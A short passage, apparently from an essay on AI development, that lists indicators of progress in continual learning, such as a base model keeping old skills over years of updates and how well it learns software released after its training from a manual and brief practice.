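Companies' behaviour will give earlier hints. If they keep updating one base model for years and it keeps its old skills, O'Neill's problem is largely solved. Patel's dilemma also implies that, as models get better at learning, companies should need fewer new environments for each piece of office software. Continued heavy spending on environments would be harder to interpret, because rehearsal may stay cheaper for common skills. A better sign would be how well a model handles software released after its training, given only the manual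 and a few days of practice.
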